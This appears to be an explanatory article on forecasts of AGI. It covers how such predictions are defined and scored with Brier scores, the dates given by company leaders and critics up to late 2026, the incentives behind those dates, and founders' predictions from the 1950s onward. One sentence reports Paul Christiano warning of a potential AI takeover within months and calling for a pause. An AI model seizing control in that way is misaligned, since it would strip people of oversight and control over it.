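# Dated predictions of AGI, robots, fusion power and AI chips, and how they have fared

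## What counts as a prediction of AGI and how one is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Computer scientists have predicted when it will arrive since the 1950s, and company heads, economists and professional forecasters now do the same. Some give a probability that a carefully worded event will happen by a certain date, which anyone can later check. Others give a year and a phrase that they don't fully define, so graders have to fill in the definition themselves and will often disagree about it.

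Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a sequence of this looser sort in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of 10 June 2025. His wording becomes less certain for later years. He wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely see" systems that reach novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this a bold prediction, subject to the "may" and to what the terms mean.

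The 2025 item is more a report than a forecast, since Altman wrote it in June of that year. To make it checkable, he would have had to specify the work (a month of bookkeeping for a small firm, say), the success rate, and how much correction a person may provide. The verb matters too. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that logs and grades prominent AI predictions, marks as a miss Altman's separate claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025. A grader could accept that verdict and still agree that agents had "arrived".

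Scoring "novel insights" requires a judge, such as journal referees, a limit on how much of the thinking a human collaborator may do, and a number in place of "likely". A year without such insights would count heavily against Altman if he meant 95%, but only mildly if he meant 60%. Robot arms in factories have done tasks in the real world for decades, so his prediction about robots was literally true before he wrote it. A stricter version would list the tasks, put the robot in a building new to it, set a maximum failure rate and rule out teleoperation (remote control by a person). Even then, "may" could mean a probability of 5% or 95%. In the same essay, Altman wrote that energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, but he gave no price or quantity.

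What these items lack is a resolution criterion, the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a prediction came true.

### Arrival in the laboratory, on sale and in wide use

The "arrival" of a laundry-folding robot can mean the date a laboratory first films a robot folding a shirt, the date a company first sells one that folds nearly any household's laundry without help, or the date a large share of households own one. These dates can be years apart, so a forecaster who meant the first and a critic who checks the third can disagree about whether the forecast failed.

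In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues make a similar distinction. They separate when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. They point out that "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be correct, because AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will exist and economists mostly forecast its effects.

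People disagree about how long the gaps last. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but this is weak evidence that the old lag has gone, because signing up for a chatbot is far easier than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. The rule is clear, but it allows a milestone to become feasible before anyone has built the system, in which case no public event marks the date.

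### Three definitions of the end point

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The core wording comes from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents in 2023 had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

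The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer definition, in which AGI is a commercially available system measured against top professionals. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). State of AI (2026), an annual report from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI.

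| | HLMI | Expert panel's AGI | "AGI 2027" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Silent |
| Human yardstick | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | Silent |
| Cost | Below human cost | At most five times human cost | Silent |
| On sale? | Not necessary | Necessary | Silent |
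| Who decides | Nobody named | A majority of the panel | The report's own graders |

Suppose that in 2029 a company sells a program that outperforms the 90th-percentile worker in every desk occupation on 95% of that worker's tasks, but costs twice as much. The program meets both of the panel's criteria. It is not HLMI, because it has no body and so cannot wire a house, still loses to people on some desk tasks, and costs more than they do. Now suppose a laboratory builds machines, including robots, that do everything better and more cheaply than people, but keeps them for its own use. These machines are HLMI but not the panel's AGI, because nobody can buy them. No fact about either system would settle the prediction "AGI 2027", an objection Lee (2026) raises in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). The deadline is also unclear. It could be the next edition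 of the report, in autumn 2027, or the end of that year.

Even a carefully worded question can leave doubt about what the forecasts mean. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could carry out every occupation, which sounds almost the same as every task. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2116 for occupations, compared with 2047 for tasks. They could not explain the gap, but suggested, among other things, that respondents pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. The panel's question has a different weakness. It asks forecasters to predict what a majority of panelists will one day agree on, and the probability of agreement is not quite the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier account of the panel, after readers objected to a similar confusion.

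The acronym HLMI doesn't have a single definition either. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, it stands for *human*-level machine intelligence and has a lower bar: doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older definition requires only the ability to carry out most professions at the level of a typical human. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues attach that older definition to results from Grace and colleagues, whose survey asked about machines that could do every task.

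Definitions of AGI vary even more among public speakers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says it must have all human cognitive capabilities, up to inventing a new theory of physics, and physical skill. Marcus (2026) quotes him at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and shares his definition. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said that AGI has been achieved, but according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he meant an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

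Forecasting platforms have to publish a test that somebody can apply, but the same test can be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this complaint about Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Its AGI question requires robotics, so a machine could fail even if it could do most remote office work. The question also leaves out long projects and original science, so a machine could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that a checkable test is usually narrower than the idea behind it, which probably makes the dates forecast on such platforms earlier.

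### What the year in a forecast means

A point date is a single year with no probability attached. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The modal year is the single most likely year, and it can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 47% spread thinly over later years and "never". Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 53%. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because the event can't happen in the past but could be delayed for a long time.

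The distinction matters for the best-known scenario in the field, *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of superhuman AI. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They therefore thought AGI probably would not arrive by the end of 2027, though the title makes it easy to mistake that year for a point prediction.

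A group's "median" usually means the middle answer, but there are other ways to combine answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. That year may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

Some forecasts also apply only if something else happens first. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, rather than the 50% that the median year alone suggests. Since the panel's conditional 75% point is 2065, the unconditional median falls in the later 2050s. These estimates are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. HLMI forecasts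 assume that science continues without major disruption, so they would be neither right nor wrong if a war closed the laboratories.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.04 and 0.36. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for judging whether a forecaster knows anything.

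Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state their real belief. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster announces *q*, the average penalty over many such questions is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Altman's "may" doesn't give a *q*, and neither does a year without a probability, unless it is read as certainty, in which case a miss gets the maximum penalty of 1.

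A single missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2027 a probability of 20%, another gives it 60%, and the year ends without it. The first gave this outcome a probability of 80% and the second 40%, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by two to one. Ten independent misses of the same kind would raise the ratio to about a thousand to one. But AGI forecasts are rarely independent. Ten people who extend the same trend will be right or wrong together, so their misses should count as closer to one miss than to ten.

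A forecaster whose median date for AGI is far off can still be scored before then, because a full forecast implies a probability for every year. But these early scores barely differ between forecasters. If AGI hasn't arrived by some near date, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0004, and one who gave it 5% gets 0.0025.

Judging a person or a publication takes many predictions, and it matters how they were chosen. A hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of predictions that have come due. A list of misses gives neither number, so a reader can't tell whether ten failures came from ten predictions or two hundred. Collecting only the most striking claims also skews the hit rate, though less severely. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the loudest predictions, and in September 2026 it counted one hit in five settled predictions. Loud claims are probably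 bolder than the rest, so the 20% hit rate applies to them and not to AI forecasting in general.

State of AI offers a better sample, since it publishes its whole list in advance and grades every item a year later. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is still 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full, and the graders are scoring their own predictions. Lee reports a rule against generous grading, under which a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them.

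Changes of mind are also hard to track. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that charts how individual researchers' median forecasts have changed, observes that most of the famous names in AI give no specific forecasts and seldom update any they do give. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* adds that, among those who do give forecasts, the same person often uses different definitions of AGI at different times.

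### The kinds of evidence

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasting methods by how they produce a date. Surveys ask AI researchers, who know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets pool many people's estimates. They do well on precise short-term questions and less well on distant ones, where a bettor's money is tied up for years. Models built on computing power estimate when there will be enough of it to match a reference point, often the human brain, whose capacity researchers can estimate only to within several orders of magnitude. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as test scores or the length of task a system can finish, and assumes the trend will continue. Scenarios work through one possible course of events in detail. Investment by the large technology companies is also an implicit forecast, but the companies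 that spend the most are often those predicting the earliest dates, so their spending is not independent evidence for those predictions.

The review rates these signals for robustness, meaning consistency and independence, not accuracy. It gives high ratings to trends in computing power and capital investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, but low ratings to specific predicted years. The high rating for the movement of forecasts is open to question, because the review also acknowledges that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. The review is also limited because language models drafted most of the prose, with people directing and checking it, and because it does not claim to be based on a systematic literature search.

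Their reason for the low mark on specific years is harder to dispute. AGI has not arrived on the definitions they use, so no forecast of its date has proved correct, and nobody has a track record on the question itself. Forecasters do have records on smaller milestones, and predicting next year's test scores well shows some skill. But Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

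## The dates now given for AGI by company leaders and their critics

Most company leaders and investors who name a year for AGI now choose one between 2027 and 2029. Their best-known critics either rule out AGI at the start of that range or expect it in the 2030s. The period Anthropic named, "late 2026 or early 2027", has already begun. The table lists predictions that were still unresolved in December 2026, roughly in order of deadline.

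| Speaker | Date of statement | Claim | Deadline | Definition | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, investor | 24 November 2026 | Claude automates 95% of Anthropic's research work | November 2027 | No rule for counting the work | Only with Anthropic's records |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 1 December 2026 | What people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" | End of 2027 | None | No |
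| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | 31 August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | All work except "shaping atoms" | Yes, one clear exception refutes it |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Around the start of 2026 | No AGI | End of 2027 | All human cognitive capabilities | Yes, if judges accept the definition |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Better-than-even chance of "minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | The cognitive tasks people can typically do | Yes, but one result says little |
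| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's own | By OpenAI, unless outsiders get access |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | AI surpasses people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | None | Loosely |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 24 November 2026 | AGI, then "full-on superintelligence" | 2027–28, then 2028 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at human level or above (AGI only) | Loosely |
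| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | The full cognitive range of the human brain | By judges |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | 2005 | Human-level AI | Around 2029 | Human-level intelligence | Loosely |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | Around 2035 | Any economically valuable task, at human level | Not for years |

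### Which claims could be scored

Musk's August claim is the easiest to refute. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* lists the fields he supposedly named, from coding to accounting and legal work, but takes the list from a summary circulating on X. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post itself, which excludes only physical work. The claim is therefore wrong if skilled people still beat the best system at even one digital task when 2027 ends. Confirming it would be much harder, since nobody can test every digital task.

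Musk has given other dates for similar claims. In July he told *The Economist* that AI would do any task better than a person within five years, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей*). In September he said AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to Jin (2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). He was answering the AI researcher François Chollet, who had reposted his own 2021 forecast that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science, so "all fields" may mean all sciences. The July and September predictions are compatible, but if the September one fails, Musk can still point to the July one, which runs until 2031.

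Altman made his latest remarks on 1 December at re:Invent, Amazon's cloud computing conference. According to a syndicated report in Business Standard, he predicted that progress will accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next models will be smarter than anything else people have ever encountered. He gave no date for AGI and made no measurable prediction.

Altman's other statements from 2026 are hard to combine into a forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that he told a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In an interview published around the start of September, which Marcus quotes, he said that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that he now thinks "it may happen". Yet *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, opens by declaring that humanity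 is close to building digital superintelligence. The word "singularity" is part of the difficulty, because Kurzweil, who helped popularise it in his 2005 book, meant an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, whereas Altman means a gradual change during which daily life still feels normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that people could take each new capability as a further sign that Altman's version has arrived, and it is difficult to see what would count as evidence against it.

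OpenAI's automated AI researcher is more a target than a forecast. The company can move staff and computing power towards the goal and decide what counts as reaching it. An outside check would need unpublished research questions and reviewers who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work. Legg's claim comes with a rough probability. If "better than even" means 55%, his Brier score will be 0.20 if minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.30 if it doesn't, so the result will barely distinguish him from someone who answered 50%.

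Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, made the most specific claims in a letter to his investors. Mint dates the letter 28 November, but *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) dates it 24 November. The earlier date must be right, because *The Wall Street Journal* reported the letter's contents on 25 November. Dina's outlet had not independently reviewed the letter, which a stock analyst later posted online.

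Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* reports his forecast that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, will be doing 95% of the company's research by November 2027, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could together take in more than $1 trillion that year. Checking the first claim requires a rule for measuring research work, since 95% of the hours and 95% of the decisions could be very different amounts of automation.

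Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* describes a different quantity from the revenue claim, an annualised revenue rate for Anthropic alone that could reach $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027, 15 times the current rate. If the rate grew by a constant percentage each month during 2027, from today's roughly $80 billion to $1.2 trillion, Anthropic would collect only about $410 billion that year. A grader who used the annual accounts could therefore reach the opposite verdict from one who multiplied December's revenue by twelve.

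His claim about 2028 is also conditional. He expects "a civilization of alien geniuses" by then unless regulators ban it.

### Whether the dates moved or only the distance shrank

Hassabis and Musk have both given enough dates for AGI to show whether their forecasts have stayed the same or slipped. Someone who says "five years away" in 2020 and "three years away" in 2022 is still predicting 2025, while someone who says "two years away" every year is moving the date a year later each time.

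| Statement | Words | Implied arrival | Midpoint | Distance to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, December 2025 | Five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 | June 2033 | 7.5 years |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | Three to five years | June 2029 to June 2031 | June 2030 | 4 years |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | April 2029 | 2.5 years |
| Musk, April 2024 | Around the end of next year | End of 2025 | – | 20 months |
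| Musk, August 2026 | By the end of next year | End of 2027 | – | 16 months |

The December figure for Hassabis comes from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which also reports that in May he suggested around 2030, or possibly sooner. The June figure comes from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) in The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news site. He gave the October figure to *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, in a profile that Mint also published as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

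The midpoint of his predicted arrival dates moved four years and two months earlier in only ten months. If his expected dates had stayed the same, "five to ten years" would have become roughly "four to nine". The October range also ends more than a year before the December range began, so he now predicts dates that he seemed to exclude less than a year ago. The range has narrowed from five years to one, which is surprisingly precise for a system that nobody has built.

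Hassabis told the magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Forecasters who expect to move a date nearer again already have reason to move it now, so if their beliefs are consistent, they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A run of revisions in one direction can happen by chance, because the evidence keeps surprising the forecaster, or because the forecaster's earlier statements lagged behind their beliefs.

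Musk's date has mostly moved later. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". By his statement of August 2026, 28 months later, the deadline had moved back 24 months, to the end of 2027. Marcus describes this as quietly pushing back the date. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later prediction, that AI will do everything digital at a superhuman level, sets a higher bar in some respects than being smarter than any one person, and it leaves out physical work. AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* adds that he had earlier forecast AGI by 2029, which is later than even the end of 2027.

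On 22 November 2026 Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that this was two days after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Musk's post didn't identify the model he meant or offer specific evidence. If he meant it literally, his August forecast had come true 13 months early, but a proof in one branch of mathematics doesn't show that AI can do everything digital.

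Kurzweil's date has not moved in either direction. It was 24 years away when his book came out and is now three years away.

### The sceptics' reasons

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models alone cannot reach human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and in his view text leaves out most of what children and animals learn by watching the world and acting in it. To plan, a system has to predict the consequences of its actions, and he thinks this requires an internal model of the world trained largely on video and other sensory data.

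In November, El Cronista reports, he replied to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself in all conditions, and that robots cannot match what an eight-year-old does without training. These examples count against Musk's unqualified announcement but not against his August forecast, which covers only digital work. They would count against Hassabis if his definition of AGI includes physical skill, as Marcus says it does.

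LeCun's examples suggest that a robot able to learn an unfamiliar household task in a few attempts would be better evidence against his view than a car that could drive anywhere after millions of hours of training. The car would meet the first half of his challenge but not the second, which concerns how quickly a system learns.

Marcus objects that language models are unreliable and still make things up in a way that people usually don't. Even a small error rate matters on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. Around the start of 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next. He also reported that, by his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 had proved correct.

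He has said more clearly than most what he would accept as evidence. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, some that ordinary people can do and others that only exceptional people can. On 2 September 2026 he said the number solved was approximately zero. He has also twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, but Musk has not answered.

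Marcus's record on the pace of progress is weaker. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would advance rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians had not yet validated that proof. Marcus could still be right that there will be no AGI by the end of 2027, because a system that finds proofs a checker can verify can still be unreliable at work where nobody checks the answer.

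Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on computer vision for driving, estimated in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was a decade away. He said that AI agents could not yet learn continually from their work or use a computer well enough to replace an employee. He concluded from self-driving that a good demonstration comes early, and that each further "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last. His argument implies a practical test of whether an employer would give an agent a human intern's job and keep it in that job.

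In an April 2026 interview that Tom's Guide summarises, Hassabis gave a very similar list of what is missing: continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. He and Karpathy therefore seem to disagree less about what today's systems lack than about how long it will take to fix, although Karpathy's estimate is now more than a year old and agents have improved since. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, adds that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test". To pass, a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, but it could do that and still fail Karpathy's test.

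### Incentives and inside knowledge

Marcus argues that nearly all of Musk's errors are in the direction that raises the price of his shares, and that technology reporters seldom check his record. The argument also applies to other leaders, because an AI laboratory has to raise very large sums, recruit engineers who take part of their pay in shares, and find buyers for those shares, all of which is easier if AGI seems close. This bias can arise without anyone lying, since people who sincerely expect AGI soon are more likely to found laboratories, and investors are more likely to fund the confident ones.

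The recent statements were made in settings that fit this account. Altman spoke beside the head of Amazon Web Services as their companies announced new joint products. Aschenbrenner was writing to investors whose fund had just lost 65% in a quarter, although it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Anthropic, the company his letter favors, is one of the fund's largest bets, and Hindustan Times notes that he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, a Hong Kong news report, Anthropic has also completed its initial public offering, so expectations about its future now directly affect its share price. Dina reports that the fund is closed to new money for now, which weakens the fundraising motive but doesn't remove it, since Aschenbrenner presumably wants his existing investors to stay.

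Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun founded a company to build an alternative to language models, and Marcus has a reputation as a critic to protect.

Company leaders' early dates for AGI are weak evidence if they would announce such dates whether or not AGI was close. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is less than three years away. Suppose also that leaders would name an early date 90% of the time if it were that close and 70% of the time if it weren't. Hearing an early date should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 24%.

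Defenders of company leaders usually reply that they see systems months before the public does, and some evidence suggests this helps. Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had mostly expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Early access and self-interest could both explain this, since the leaders were closer to the truth than most people but still erred in the direction that suits them. Stretching Hassabis's "two to three years" by the same factor gives two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035, a range that extends to Karpathy's estimate of a decade. But Todd's ratio describes short-term predictions and may not hold over years, since seeing an unreleased model probably helps much more in predicting next year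 than 2029.

Outsiders who see inside a laboratory but own no shares in it provide a better test. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report from inside Anthropic. Several forecasters then moved their dates earlier, including the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a podcast interview in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

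This supports the inside-knowledge explanation, but not decisively. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to believe early dates, and Mowshowitz thinks some of them are overreacting while others are only now accepting what the laboratories had already said. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Statements that would cost the speaker money are also informative. Amodei has called for the industry to pace frontier development. Aschenbrenner estimates that "heavy" restrictions would cut the annualised revenue Anthropic could reach by the end of 2027 from $1.2 trillion to $420 billion. A chief executive who only wanted to raise the share price would have little reason to ask for that, unless he expected the restrictions to hurt his competitors more.

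A laboratory's internal plans and board papers would strongly support the incentive account if they consistently assumed later dates than its chief executive gave in public. Matching dates would show that the leaders were sincere, but not that they were right. To test their accuracy, laboratories could deposit sealed forecasts of what their systems will do in the next 12 months, and outsiders could forecast the same questions from public information. Inside knowledge should give the insiders better scores, and a bias towards early dates should make them err mostly by expecting progress too soon.

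## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to the 2010s

In the 1950s and 1960s, several of the researchers who had just founded the field of AI predicted when it would succeed. Most of their dates were decades too early. Critics of present forecasts cite these predictions, but often get the year, the context or even the speaker's words wrong.

### The founders' dates

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. No program had managed this by 2000, but chatbots have since done so, about 25 years late. Fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes is still much easier than doing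 everything people do.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a lecture they prepared together and Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who laughed at the chess prediction, "because I knew too much about chess".

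None of the four predictions had clearly come true by the end of 1967. According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry on a website that logs failed AI predictions, the best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten.

The lecture also claimed, more broadly, that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that this claim has no explicit timeline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) gives a horizon of about ten years for the lecture's predictions, but that horizon applies only to the four narrower ones.

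Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon predicts in the same passage that people will keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. But comparative advantage explains why people might still have jobs when machines can do all of them, so it doesn't weaken the claim about what machines would be technically able to do. That claim was wrong by either deadline.

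The 1970 quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, is much less reliable. Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it when the article appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and said in an interview published in 1997 that Darrach had made the quotation up. Darrach was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelt the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and claimed it could travel about the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen.

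Minsky recalled believing at the time that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. Even setting aside the disputed quotation, Minsky was too optimistic, since he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

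The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly predicted major advances in machine intelligence about two decades ahead. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that the explosion of machine-led science he expected to follow would come in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine far beyond any human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years. These events differ somewhat, but the predicted wait hardly shrank, at 20 years in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970.

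### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Good's dates fit an old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested that claim in *How We're Predicting AI*, using predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

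Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer if the source was a survey. If someone had predicted only a machine somewhat weaker or stronger than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Because he took midpoints, someone who says AI will come "within about 100 years" gets a date 50 years earlier than someone who says "in about 100 years", though both may mean the same thing.

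Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 forecast AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failures. They found no support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had predicted AI within five years of their expected death.

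The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public data had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were entries whose prediction method the coders had labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others were counted in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert.

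Sotala (2016), in a note with the same title, accepted the correction but argued that the overall conclusion stands, because experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions proved false, and the psychology of expertise gives little reason to expect them to predict AI well. Experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI can do neither. By then the mistaken comparison had reappeared in a second paper, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

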